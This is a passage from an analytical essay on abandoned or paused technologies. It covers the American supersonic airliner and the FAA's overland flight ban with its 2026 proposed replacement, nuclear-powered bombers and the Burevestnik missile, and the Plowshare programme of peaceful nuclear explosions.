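Economists also helped the opposition. Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had worked on the programme inside the government, organised the Coalition Against the SST in 1970. With two Senate aides, the coalition persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the aircraft. They ranged from Milton Friedman, a champion of free markets, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who favoured a large role for government, which made the objection hard to dismiss as partisan. When the Transportation Department sent congressmen a map of the subcontracts their states would receive, George Eads of Princeton drew another showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the programme than they would get back.

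Moss also calculated that the aircraft would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as a 747. A fleet of 500 would use almost as much fuel each day as all 105 million motor vehicles in the country. The Transportation Department preferred to multiply speed by seats, which made the supersonic aircraft twice as "productive" as a 747 but left out its short range, tiny cargo capacity and time on the ground.

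Another objection came from inside the administration. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the new Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft could, over some years, raise the amount of water vapour in the upper atmosphere by 50 to 100 per cent, warming the surface and destroying some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Train was right that the question needed study, but by 1974 scientists thought that water vapour mattered less than he had suggested and that nitrogen oxides from the engines perhaps mattered much more.

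For years, objections to the supersonic airliner had not affected the votes in Congress. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, Boeing's home state, sat on the committees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending. After a vote in 1967 he boasted that he could have won over half of the nineteen senators who voted against the programme if he had needed them. The 1969 appropriation passed as easily as earlier ones. In 1970, however, the House approved funding by only 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Both chambers voted to end the programme in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it. The House tried to revive it that May, but the Senate refused.

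### Cost or environment

Primack and von Hippel conclude that noise and pollution brought the aircraft to national attention, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because the money could be better spent elsewhere. In their view, expert testimony that the aircraft was premature and barely economic was decisive.

The timing suggests that environmental opposition mattered more to the vote than an economic explanation allows. The Stanford institute had rejected the economic case by 1963, and Nixon's panels did so in 1969, yet Congress kept funding the aircraft. The economics did not get dramatically worse between the easy vote of 1969 and the defeat of December 1970, but public attention grew. Environmental groups made the aircraft an issue in the 1970 elections, and many senators who had voted for it had to promise their constituents that they would oppose it. An aide to Senator Magnuson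 later explained that trading votes and twisting arms works only when the whole country isn't watching. Some senators may also have thought their vote would have no effect, since the opposition had always lost.

The economy was also weak in 1970 and the budget was tight, which made a subsidy of hundreds of millions of dollars a year harder to defend. The environmental campaign came at the same time, so the votes alone can't show how much was due to the campaign and how much to the lack of money.

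Congress withdrew a subsidy but did not forbid anyone to build the aircraft. Boeing could have continued with its own money or looked for investors, and it did not. If the project had been a good business ended by environmental politics, somebody should have been willing to pay for it. Cost therefore better explains why no American supersonic airliner exists, though the environmental campaign better explains the timing of the programme's end.

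The sonic boom was an economic problem as well as an environmental one. If people had tolerated the aircraft overhead, it could have flown at supersonic speed between New York and Los Angeles, and its makers could have sold many more. Because it had to stay subsonic over land, it could make money only on ocean routes. A larger aircraft was the obvious remedy for the other economic problems, but it made the boom worse.

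### Concorde and the Tu-144

Concorde survived doubts like those that ended the American aircraft, partly because its governments could not stop as easily. The American programme needed money from Congress every year, whereas the Anglo-French treaty of 1962 had no withdrawal clause. A new British government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but its lawyers warned that France might sue, and the work continued. The two governments spent more than a billion pounds on development and never recovered it from sales.

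The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) overlooks the Tu-144 when it calls Concorde the only passenger jet to fly faster than sound. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the aircraft carried passengers only from November 1977 to June 1978, about once a week, on a route entirely over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. The Soviet state could disregard noise complaints and ticket prices, but it still withdrew the aircraft from passenger service. The Tu-144 was unreliable, so its withdrawal is weak evidence about demand, but it does suggest that permission to fly over land would not have been enough to keep supersonic airliners in service.

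Concorde's record is better evidence about demand. It began passenger service in 1976 and halved the time between London and New York. Airlines had once held options on more than seventy. Pan American and Trans World Airlines gave theirs up in January 1973, before the American ban took effect, and most of the others followed. Only the state-owned airlines of Britain and France, the countries that built Concorde, bought any. British Airways eventually made an operating profit with it because some passengers would pay several times the ordinary fare to save three hours, but the British state had already absorbed the cost of developing it. British Airways flew about two and a half million people on Concorde in twenty-seven years, fewer than now pass through Heathrow in a fortnight.

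An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000 and killed 113 people. Business travel fell after the attacks of September 2001, and Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the aircraft's parts, decided to stop supporting it. Air France and British Airways retired their Concordes in 2003 without any government ordering them to.

So there was a market for Concorde, but it was far too small to cover the cost of developing the aircraft. Concorde may be a poor guide to demand for supersonic travel in general, because it had only about a hundred seats, burned a great deal of fuel, could not cross the Pacific without stopping and had to slow down over most inhabited land. A better aircraft would presumably have found more customers, but how many more is unknown because nobody has built one.

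### The ban and its proposed replacement

Nixon's administration promised in 1969 that the American aircraft would not fly supersonically over the United States. In 1973 the FAA extended this promise to all civil aircraft with a rule that forbids them to exceed the speed of sound over the country without special permission, which the agency grants only for testing. Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff the most credit for this outcome.

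The FAA said at the time that it wanted to protect people from booms and had no objection to speed itself. Researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms in flight, so the FAA banned supersonic speed, which was easy to check, as a stand-in for noise. It also foresaw that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and said that test permits would give manufacturers a chance to prove it. In 1978 it added a rule against booms that reach the coast from aircraft flying offshore. In 1990 it proposed take-off and landing limits for future supersonic aircraft, but dropped the idea four years later because it wanted more research.

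In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and to issue final noise standards by June 2027. In mid-2026 the FAA proposed allowing supersonic flight over land if the boom's overpressure at the ground was no more than 0.11 psf, about a twelfth of the Oklahoma City average. Operators would first have to show the FAA, by measurement or modelling, that their flights would stay within the limit.

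This is stricter than it may sound. The number comes mainly from NASA flights that used a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on the fact that sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. Air is usually warmer near the ground, so a shock wave bends as it descends. In calm air it turns back upward at the height where sound travels as fast as the aircraft is flying. It never reaches the ground if the aircraft flies more slowly than sound does at ground level. In a standard atmosphere, sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and 295 at cruising height, so the limit is

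highest Mach number without a boom ≈ 340 / 295 ≈ 1.15

where the Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound around it. Winds and weather shift the limit from day to day. NASA found that what reaches the ground below it is a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise. The figure of 0.11 psf is roughly what remains after a boom has missed the ground. It does not tell us how much boom people will put up with.

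Ordinary airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, so an aircraft at Mach 1.15 would be about a third faster and might save an hour between New York and Los Angeles. Concorde flew at Mach 2. The proposal would allow supersonic flight over land but keep the ban on sonic booms nearly intact. It would not allow a quieter kind of boom if the pressure exceeded 0.11 psf, because the FAA thinks that technology needs more research. A later rule is to cover noise at take-off and landing, and the FAA doesn't expect any manufacturer to apply for certification based on this rule alone. The only savings the agency could quantify were about $2.4 million in paperwork.

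Congress was also moving to lift the ban. The House had passed the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act by early June, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026), but a bill must also pass the Senate before it can bind the FAA. The FAA gave the public 45 days to comment on its own proposal and appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

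### The aircraft now in testing

NASA is trying to make the sonic boom quieter. Its experimental X-59 has a long, thin shape meant to stop shock waves from merging into two strong ones. It first flew in October 2025 and exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at about 55,000 feet, the speed and height NASA wants for its noise tests. By the end of October it had flown more than 40 times and reached Mach 1.53, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026). NASA took ownership from the builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November, according to D'Urso's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review* (2026).

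None of this yet shows how loud the X-59 is to people below. GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) reports that an F-15 fighter accompanied it on the June flight, and the fighter's own boom would have drowned out the X-59's sound. NASA will next measure the X-59's noise over a test range. It then plans to fly over several American communities, survey the residents, and give the results to regulators. This in effect repeats the 1964 Oklahoma City test with a quieter aircraft and in more than one city. Unlike the 1964 survey, it may give regulators a curve relating loudness to annoyance, which they could use to set a limit.

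Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, is the best-known firm trying to sell a new supersonic airliner. In February 2025 its small demonstrator flew supersonically with Mach cutoff, meaning that its sonic boom did not reach the ground. The planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at Mach 1.7. Boom first ran the core of its engine on 21 November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). The core will first be used in 42-megawatt electricity generators for data centres, which the company plans to deliver from mid-2027. The complete airliner engine needs further development and certification.

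Selling generators could help the airliner by paying for an engine that no airline would finance, or delay it if generators turn out to be the better business. United Airlines has agreed to buy fifteen Overtures if they meet its requirements and has an option on 35 more. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that Boom would miss its 2029 target (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). Conditional orders are weak evidence of demand. Pan American's options on Concorde helped push Kennedy into the American programme, but the airline never bought a Concorde.

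### Abandonment or pause

The 1971 vote was an act of restraint, because Congress stopped the programme while Boeing, the FAA and the president still wanted the aircraft. Congress didn't need to keep refusing for long. After 1971 no manufacturer produced a plan that investors would back, and the programme became an ordinary abandonment. Concorde's retirement was an abandonment from the start, since the airlines gave it up.

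The ban on flight over land comes closer to a pause tied to a measurable harm. The FAA named the harm in 1973 and described what would make the ban unnecessary, and its 2026 proposal follows the same reasoning. But a pause is normally expected to end, and the FAA had no end date in mind. It also gave no number for how quiet an aircraft had to be, so manufacturers had no target to design for, which is one reason the ban has lasted fifty-three years. Measurements of sonic booms in pounds per square foot were available in 1963, but somebody still had to decide how strong a boom people should have to bear.

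Supporters of repeal tend to treat the ban as the main obstacle. The strongest evidence against this view is that supersonic flight over the oceans has remained legal, yet no airline has offered it since 2003. Supporters can reply, perhaps correctly, that ocean routes alone are too few to repay the cost of developing an aircraft. Lifting the ban under the FAA's terms would not settle the argument, because an airliner limited to about Mach 1.15 over land would gain only part of the advantage that was supposed to create the market. A fair test would require a rule that permits a quiet boom at full speed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets such standards, does not expect to finish one before 2031.

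## Nuclear-powered aircraft: overtaken by the ballistic missile

Ten years before Congress stopped the supersonic airliner, the American government abandoned a billion-dollar project to build a nuclear-powered bomber. From 1946 to 1961 the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear research and weapons, tried to develop an aircraft that a reactor could keep in the air for days. Their engineers ran jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground and carried a working reactor on flights over Texas, but they never flew an aircraft on nuclear power.

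### How a reactor would drive a jet engine

A jet engine draws in air, compresses it, heats it and lets it expand out of the back. An ordinary engine heats the air by burning kerosene, but a nuclear reactor can supply the heat instead. A reactor uses little more than a gram of uranium a day for each megawatt it produces, so the weight of fuel would no longer limit the aircraft's range.

The American programme tried two ways of transferring the reactor's heat to the air. In the direct cycle, which General Electric developed, the compressor forces air through channels in the reactor core, where it touches the hot fuel elements, and then on to the turbine. This design is simple and fairly light, but neutrons make some of the passing air radioactive, and fission products and particles of worn metal can escape with the exhaust.

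Pratt & Whitney's indirect cycle kept the air out of the reactor. Liquid metal carried heat from the core to a heat exchanger, where a second loop of liquid metal picked it up and carried it to radiators inside the jet engines. The exhaust would have been much cleaner, but the pumps, pipes and exchangers added weight, and a heat exchanger is "one more thing to break in flight" (Scientific American, *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works*).

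### The weight of the shield

Neither cycle solved the problem of shielding the crew. A reactor gives off gamma rays and neutrons, which would quickly kill anyone sitting near it without protection. Lead and other dense metals are good at stopping gamma rays, while hydrogen-rich materials such as water and rubber are good at slowing neutrons. The US Navy launched its first nuclear-powered submarine, *Nautilus*, in 1954. A submarine can carry a heavy shield because water holds it up, but an aircraft's wings have to lift the shield's full weight.

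Each extra layer of shield cuts the radiation by the same fraction, so the dose in the cockpit is roughly

dose ∝ P × e^(−x/L) / r²

where P is the reactor's power, x is the thickness of the shield, L is the thickness that cuts the radiation to about 37 per cent, and r is the distance from the reactor to the crew. Doubling the power requires an extra thickness of about 0.7 L, whether the reactor is large or small. Shield weight therefore grows much more slowly than power, which pushed designers towards enormous aircraft. The distance term is why they put the crew in the nose and the reactor near the tail. The cockpit needed some shielding on every side, because air scatters radiation back towards it.

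An ordinary bomber also gets lighter as it burns fuel, whereas a nuclear bomber would have landed as heavy as it was at takeoff, with an intensely radioactive reactor on board.

The Air Force tested shielding on a B-36 bomber that a tornado had damaged in 1952. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers*, engineers gave it a new nose section, lined with lead and rubber, that weighed nearly 12 tons. They put a water barrier behind the cockpit and a 35,000-pound reactor in the rear bomb bay. The converted bomber, the NB-36H, first flew with the reactor in September 1955 and had made 47 flights by March 1957. The reactor ran for 89 of the 215 flight hours but gave no thrust. A second aircraft followed with technicians to measure the radiation, and a third carried parachutists who would seal off the site if the bomber crashed.

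The one-megawatt reactor and the cockpit section together weighed about 59,000 pounds, a seventh of the bomber's maximum take-off weight. General Electric designed a later test reactor for up to 35 megawatts, which might have driven two jet engines, but the bomber planned at the end of the programme had four engines. By the formula above, raising the power from 1 to 35 megawatts at the same dose requires another 3.6 L of shield, or roughly 35 centimetres of water. Some supporters proposed to save shield weight by choosing older airmen, who would probably die of other causes before radiation could give them a fatal illness.

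### Fifteen years without a prototype

GAO, the office that audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the programme after it ended and put the total cost at about $1,040 million, with $839 million spent on operations and $201 million on facilities and equipment. The Air Force and the AEC paid almost equal shares. Of the operating money, $468 million went to the direct cycle and $209 million to the indirect cycle. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype.

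The best technical result came from General Electric, which first ran modified jet engines on reactor heat in 1956 and kept them running for 64 hours straight in 1958. This is good evidence that a reactor could drive a jet engine long enough to be useful. But the engines were on an enormous test stand, where weight didn't matter and there was no crew to protect. The MIT engineers Hecla and Kemp (2026) report in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* that the direct-cycle tests also had mixed success in keeping the exhaust clean.

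The auditors criticised how the government managed the work. The Air Force moved from general research to a crash programme for a weapon and back again. In 1956 it dropped Weapon System 125-A, its planned nuclear bomber. During one change of direction, the AEC warned that it would be deplorable to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then find that nobody required it. Another time, the AEC waited more than two years for a Defense Department decision. Buildings that had cost about $17 million were unused or nearly unused. The AEC also agreed to a flight-test base at its Idaho site but changed its mind after the designers had spent about $780,000.

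Better managers would probably not have produced a nuclear aircraft, because the Air Force had alternatives that improved every year. GAO noted that the ballistic missile programme began at about the same time as the nuclear aircraft, and that ordinary aircraft were also advancing quickly. The nuclear aircraft's shifting goals were probably more a result of that competition than a separate cause of failure. Members of Congress did blame management in 1955, when a committee met aboard the submerged *Nautilus* and told the Air Force and the AEC to "stop dawdling". Admiral Hyman Rickover had given the Navy's reactor project a single leader and a steady purpose, but the Navy also had no other way to keep a submarine under water for weeks.

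### The Soviet bomber of December 1958

Americans were already alarmed about Soviet technology after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In December 1958 *Aviation Week*, an influential trade magazine, reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. Its editor blamed the "technical timidity" and "penny pinching" of American political leaders.

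The report was false. The aircraft that Western intelligence called Bounder was the Myasishchev M-50, which burned ordinary fuel. Details in the article matched classified intelligence reports, so some historians suspect a leak intended to win support for the American programme. Within days, President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that there was no reliable evidence of a Soviet nuclear aircraft, but a toy company still sold a model kit of one.

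Smithsonian magazine argues that fear of the Soviet Union kept the programme going, and the money did continue until 1961. That fear may have protected the research budget for two years, but it did not produce an order for an aircraft. In March 1959 Convair won a competition to develop two nuclear-powered aeroplanes, but the Air Force declined to approve them. It let Convair do design work instead, which by October 1960 had become the NX-2, a slower experimental aircraft meant to work with either propulsion cycle. Meanwhile the Air Force began putting a radiation laboratory run by Lockheed, the other airframe contractor, on standby.

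### Kennedy's reason and General Electric's

President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, two months after taking office. He told Congress that after nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion, the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote".

General Electric instead blamed the lack of a military requirement. David Shaw, who ran its nuclear aircraft department, said early in 1961 that the direct-cycle engine would be ready to install as soon as there was an airframe for it. By this account, the engineers had done their part, but the government had never decided what the aircraft was for. GAO's findings support the claim about the government. As late as 1959, the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy complained that the programme had no firm objectives.

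Shaw was too optimistic about the engine, which nobody had yet made fit to fly. But his explanation overlaps with Kennedy's, because an aircraft's military usefulness depends on what else can do the job. An early MIT study for the AEC had concluded that nuclear flight was possible but that newer technology would probably make the aircraft obsolete. By 1961 this had largely happened. The first Atlas intercontinental missiles had been on alert since 1959 and could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour. The submarine *George Washington*, which an enemy could not easily find and destroy, had begun its first patrol with Polaris missiles in November 1960. Tanker aircraft could refuel ordinary bombers in flight. The Defense Department's failure to write a requirement was partly due to poor management, but a good requirement had also become hard to write.

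### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union did start a nuclear aircraft programme in 1955, for much the same reasons as the Americans. In 1961 it flew a reactor in a modified Tu-95 bomber to study shielding, again without using the reactor for thrust. The Tupolev design bureau used the measurements to plan a nuclear-powered version, the Tu-119, but it never got beyond the design stage. Some planners had imagined flying boats that could carry 1,000 passengers.

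Interest continued for a time. Hecla and Kemp describe two small experimental reactors, apparently for aircraft propulsion, one of which first ran in 1974. There is very little evidence for reports that the Soviets later flew a reactor in a large An-22 transport.

Soviet designers did not need annual funding votes from a legislature, and the public could not object to reactors flying overhead. Their work still stopped at about the same stage as the American work, after a reactor had been flown on an aircraft but not used to power it. This suggests that the shielding problem and the ballistic missile mattered more than anything specific to American politics. The two cases are not fully independent, however, because each country was partly reacting to the other, and the American cancellation removed one Soviet reason to continue.

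### Restraint or replacement

The answers to the four questions about restraint are mixed here. The engine ran and the reactor flew, but no aircraft combined them, so it is uncertain whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was feasible. General Electric, Convair and some members of Congress still wanted the aircraft, but the Defense Department, the only possible customer, had never firmly said it wanted one. Kennedy deliberately stopped the program. Nobody has seriously tried to build a crewed nuclear aircraft since, so his decision has not been tested.

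The cancellation can reasonably be called restraint. Kennedy overruled contractors who still wanted the aircraft, as Congress overruled Boeing on the supersonic transport in 1971. Missiles had not entirely ended the need for long bomber flights, since the Air Force kept B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock for most of the 1960s. Officials also worried that a reactor might crash near a town.

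The case that other technologies replaced the nuclear-powered aircraft is stronger. Tankers met the remaining need for endurance without a reactor or a shield. Fear of contamination was real but does not seem to have been decisive, because the Air Force accepted a similar risk when it flew B-52s on patrol with nuclear weapons, which it found useful. Two of these B-52s crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and scattered plutonium. The Air Force ended the patrols only after the second crash.

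Project Pluto was an American plan for a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would fly at treetop height at more than three times the speed of sound. Its engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on its own speed to squeeze the incoming air. The missile had no crew to protect, so it avoided the shielding problem that had burdened the bomber. In 1964 engineers in Nevada ran its reactor for five minutes at 513 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 pounds of thrust, according to NPR's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). The government cancelled Pluto the same year. Hecla and Kemp attribute the end of both Pluto and an earlier plan to put a reactor in the Snark cruise missile to Congress's view that nuclear propulsion lacked a clear military purpose.

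Pluto carried no crew and its engine worked in ground tests, yet it was still abandoned once ballistic missiles could do the job. Shielding alone could well have ended the bomber programme, but Pluto's cancellation suggests that ballistic missiles would have been enough to end it. Kennedy's decision fits the definition of restraint in a narrow sense, because contractors still wanted the work. His decision explains when the programme ended, but the availability of ballistic missiles better explains why nobody revived it.

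### Burevestnik

Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik ("storm petrel"), in March 2018. Russian media date the project to 2001. According to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), Russia had tested it at least 13 times by 2019, with two partial successes by US intelligence's count. In August 2019 an explosion during the recovery of a test missile killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and two more people died later. Hecla and Kemp think the reactor accidentally started a chain reaction.

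In October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, told President Vladimir Putin that a Burevestnik missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Putin declared the testing complete and ordered preparations for deployment. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season*, reports that Norway's military intelligence confirmed the flight and said it had lasted much longer than earlier ones, but gave no distance. NPR notes that if Hecla and Kemp are right about how the missile works, this was the first nuclear-powered flight by any aircraft.

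| Machine | Reactor power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NB-36H bomber, 1955–57 | 1 megawatt | Reactor flew but gave no thrust |
| General Electric engines, 1956–61 | Up to 35 megawatts | Jet engines ran on the ground for up to 64 hours |
| Project Pluto, 1964 | 513 megawatts | Ramjet ran on the ground for five minutes |
| Burevestnik, 2025 | About 4.3 megawatts (estimate) | 15 hours in the air, according to Russia |

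Hecla and Kemp worked out the missile's size from Russian videos, using objects of known dimensions, such as a fire extinguisher and a desk, for scale. They then estimated its weight, its drag and the power it would need. They estimate that it is 9.5 metres long and weighs about 3,300 kilograms, of which the reactor and its shielding could take up about 1,100. The reactor and shielded cockpit section of the NB-36H weighed about eight times as much as the entire missile. They conclude that the engine is most likely a direct-cycle turbojet, the type General Electric had worked on, although they can't rule out an indirect cycle. The missile's shape is wrong for supersonic flight, which all but excludes a Pluto-style ramjet.

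The design is plausible, but that doesn't prove the missile flew on its reactor. Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, which fits the speed that Hecla and Kemp estimated from the videos, but anyone inventing the figures could have chosen them to fit. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *a possible design for burevestnik* (2026) calls the public evidence slender and expresses doubt that the missile's usefulness can match its cost.

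Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that he knew of no radiation detection by Norwegian or other international monitoring networks after the flights. Hecla and Kemp's model implies that 15 hours of cruising would make more than 300 terabecquerels of radioactive gas from the air alone. Nearly all of it would be argon-41, which loses half its activity every 1.8 hours, so only about one part in ten thousand would be left after a day. They think gases from the fuel would very probably leak too, and some of those last for days. The lack of a known detection is therefore weak evidence against a long reactor-powered flight, since the wind may have carried the gases away from the monitors.

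Russia has kept preparing for tests despite Putin's announcement. In August 2026 both of its specialised missile-tracking aircraft and a group of support ships gathered around Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where it launches the missile. Iversen thought the ships' first trip to their stations was a rehearsal. Russia may want to test missiles from its production line, or the weapon may have been less finished than Putin claimed.

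Work on nuclear-powered flight stopped in 1961, but not for good. By Russia's account, work on reactor-driven jet engines resumed forty years later and led to the Burevestnik missile. The crewed aircraft that the Air Force wanted remains abandoned. Burevestnik avoids the shielding problem because it has no crew, so it is not evidence that a nuclear bomber could have worked.

Burevestnik also shows how work on a technology abandoned for a substitute can resume. Russian publications describe the missile as an answer to American missile defences, which might one day make ballistic missiles less certain to reach their targets. A cruise missile with almost unlimited range could approach from an unexpected direction. Hecla and Kemp accept this as a hedge, but point out that Russia can already retaliate with its existing weapons and that a subsonic missile can be intercepted once detected. They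 think prestige is a large part of the appeal. A government that wants a weapon for prestige does not need it to be better than the substitute.

Hecla and Kemp warn of a wider race in nuclear-powered aircraft, and think drones that could stay up for weeks might replace lost satellites. Most recent research papers on uncrewed nuclear aircraft come from China, but all those published since 2018 describe calculations rather than experiments.

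## Peaceful nuclear explosions: ended by cost, fallout and treaty

In December 1961, the AEC set off a nuclear explosion in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, to explore how civilian engineers could use one. It was the first of 27 tests in Plowshare, a programme named after the biblical prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. The Soviet Union later carried out 122 peaceful explosions. Many of them achieved their engineering goals, but no country has set one off since 1988.

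### Craters and chimneys

A nuclear explosion close to the surface throws out earth and leaves a crater. Engineers hoped to use craters as harbours and reservoirs, and rows of craters as canals or cuts through mountains for roads and railways. An explosion deep underground melts and vaporises the rock around it, forming a cavity. In salt the cavity can stay open, so it could store oil or gas. In most other rock the roof falls in and leaves a tall chimney of rubble, through which trapped gas can flow to a well.

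Price was the main attraction, because a large hydrogen bomb costs little more than a small one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, an official history, gives the AEC's 1964 price projections for industry. A 10-kiloton device (equal to 10,000 tons of TNT) would cost $350,000, or $35 per ton of TNT, and a 2-megaton device would cost $600,000, or 30 cents per ton.

A bigger explosion has to go deeper to have the same effect at the surface, so engineers compare explosions by their scaled depth:

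scaled depth = d / W^(1/3.4)

where d is the depth in metres and W is the yield in kilotons. The best craters come from scaled depths of about 50. At that depth the ground bursts open, and some of the radioactive material escapes with the earth. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, reports how much escaped from two Soviet craters. Gasbuggy, an American gas experiment, shows how much deeper a contained explosion was.

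| Explosion | Yield | Depth | Scaled depth | Radioactivity released at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chagan, 1965 | 140 kilotons | 178 m | 42 | About 20 per cent |
| Sary-Uzen, 1965 | 1.1 kilotons | 48 m | 47 | 3.5 per cent |
| Gasbuggy, 1967 | 29 kilotons | 1,292 m | 480 | Contained |

Depth explains only part of the difference between the two craters. The rock at Chagan was full of water, which almost certainly helped the radioactivity to escape. Burying the device deeper reduced fallout, but beyond a certain depth an explosion leaves no crater, so excavation needed a cleaner device. Splitting atoms (fission) produces most of the long-lived radioactive waste, while fusion produces very little, so American designers spent nine tests between 1963 and 1970 reducing the share of energy that came from fission. They ended with a design that would put no more fission products into the air than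 a 20-ton fission explosion, but its neutrons would still make the surrounding ground radioactive.

Explosions meant to be contained sometimes leaked too. In the 1961 Gnome test near Carlsbad, radioactive gas escaped through the access tunnel in front of invited observers. According to Physics Today, officials had to close the exit road and wash down cars.

### What Edward Teller promised

The idea came from bomb designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, who pressed for a civilian programme. The AEC approved one in June 1957. That September a weapons test in Nevada showed that an explosion could stay underground, which made the proposals look much more practical. In October 1958 the physicist Edward Teller, then Livermore's director, sent the AEC a list of projects that included two harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaska Peninsula and extracting oil from tar sands.

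Teller presented this future as a matter of course. "We will change the earth's surface to suit us," he wrote in 1962. He was predicting that people would use hydrogen bombs for excavation; nobody doubted that the bombs could do it.

Livermore also had its own reason to want the programme, because an exemption for peaceful explosions would leave it something to test under a ban on weapons testing. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban, which Teller opposed. The chief Soviet delegate to a conference in Geneva that year called Plowshare a cover for weapons testing. The accusation was self-serving, and the scientists' enthusiasm for canals seems to have been genuine, but the suspicion was reasonable.

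### Project Chariot

The most advanced excavation plan was Project Chariot, which would have created a harbour at Cape Thompson on the north-west coast of Alaska. By November 1960 the AEC intended to dig the basin with a 200-kiloton explosion and the channel to the sea with four 20-kiloton explosions. Together they would have been almost twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The sea there is frozen for most of the year, so few ships would have used the harbour, and the AEC therefore came to justify Chariot as an experiment.

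Its opponents were the Inupiat people of Point Hope, a village about thirty miles away, and some of the biologists the AEC had paid to study the area. The villagers hunted caribou near the site, and in 1961 their council wrote to President Kennedy to object. The biologists pointed out that lichens absorb fallout from the air, caribou live on lichens in winter, and the villagers lived on caribou. The average level of fallout would therefore understate the villagers' exposure. Two of the biologists, William Pruitt and Leslie Viereck, lost their university posts after disputing the AEC's account of their findings.

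The AEC gave up the plan in 1962. The U.S. Department of Energy attributes the cancellation to environmental concerns and technical problems, which led to further studies and delays. By then the AEC also had less need of Chariot, because in July 1962 it had exploded a 104-kiloton device called Sedan beneath the Nevada desert. The explosion moved 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 390 metres wide and almost 100 metres deep, giving the engineers much of the information they had wanted from Alaska.

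### A second Panama canal

After Chariot, almost all the excavation research served a plan for a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific, built at sea level so that ships would not need locks like those of the Panama Canal. President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission in 1965 to study possible routes, two in Panama and one in Colombia. In March 1968 the AEC tested the method in Nevada by exploding a row of five 1-kiloton devices at once, which made a ditch 261 metres long, 77 metres wide and 20 metres deep.

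A real canal would have needed much larger explosions in a rainy, inhabited country. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a chapter of a report on American testing, says planners expected fallout over 16,000 square kilometres. They would have had to move everyone out of that area until some months after the last explosion. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had told senators in 1963 that nobody could dig such a canal in a small country without renegotiating the new test ban treaty.

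In its December 1970 report, the commission was confident that someday "nuclear explosions will be used in a wide variety of massive earth-moving projects", but in the same sentence it advised the government not to base any decision about the canal on that expectation. The advice had more effect than the prediction, and the AEC wound down its excavation work in the early 1970s.

### Gas with tritium in it

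Gas was a better prospect. Large amounts of it lay in the Rocky Mountain states in rock so dense that it hardly flowed, and an explosion could crack the rock open. The AEC and private companies tried this three times:

- Gasbuggy, near Farmington, New Mexico, in December 1967: 29 kilotons.
- Rulison, near Grand Valley, Colorado, in September 1969: 40 kilotons.
- Rio Blanco, near Rifle, Colorado, in May 1973: three devices of 33 kilotons each, in one well.

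Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports that Gasbuggy raised gas production to between six and eight times its previous rate. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Tritium replaces ordinary hydrogen in some of the gas molecules, so a filter cannot remove it. Designers built a special device for Rio Blanco to reduce the amount of tritium, and Nordyke says that commercial use would have exposed the public to a radiation dose of less than one per cent of natural background. In 1970 a federal judge in Colorado also found that burning off gas from Rulison did not threaten public health.

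The estimates may well have been right, but customers had no reason to accept even a small dose, since gas from a nuclear well burns like any other gas. Households would have been exposed to tritium so that the producer could sell more gas. A utility that sold the gas would have had to explain this to its customers, when it could usually buy gas from another supplier.

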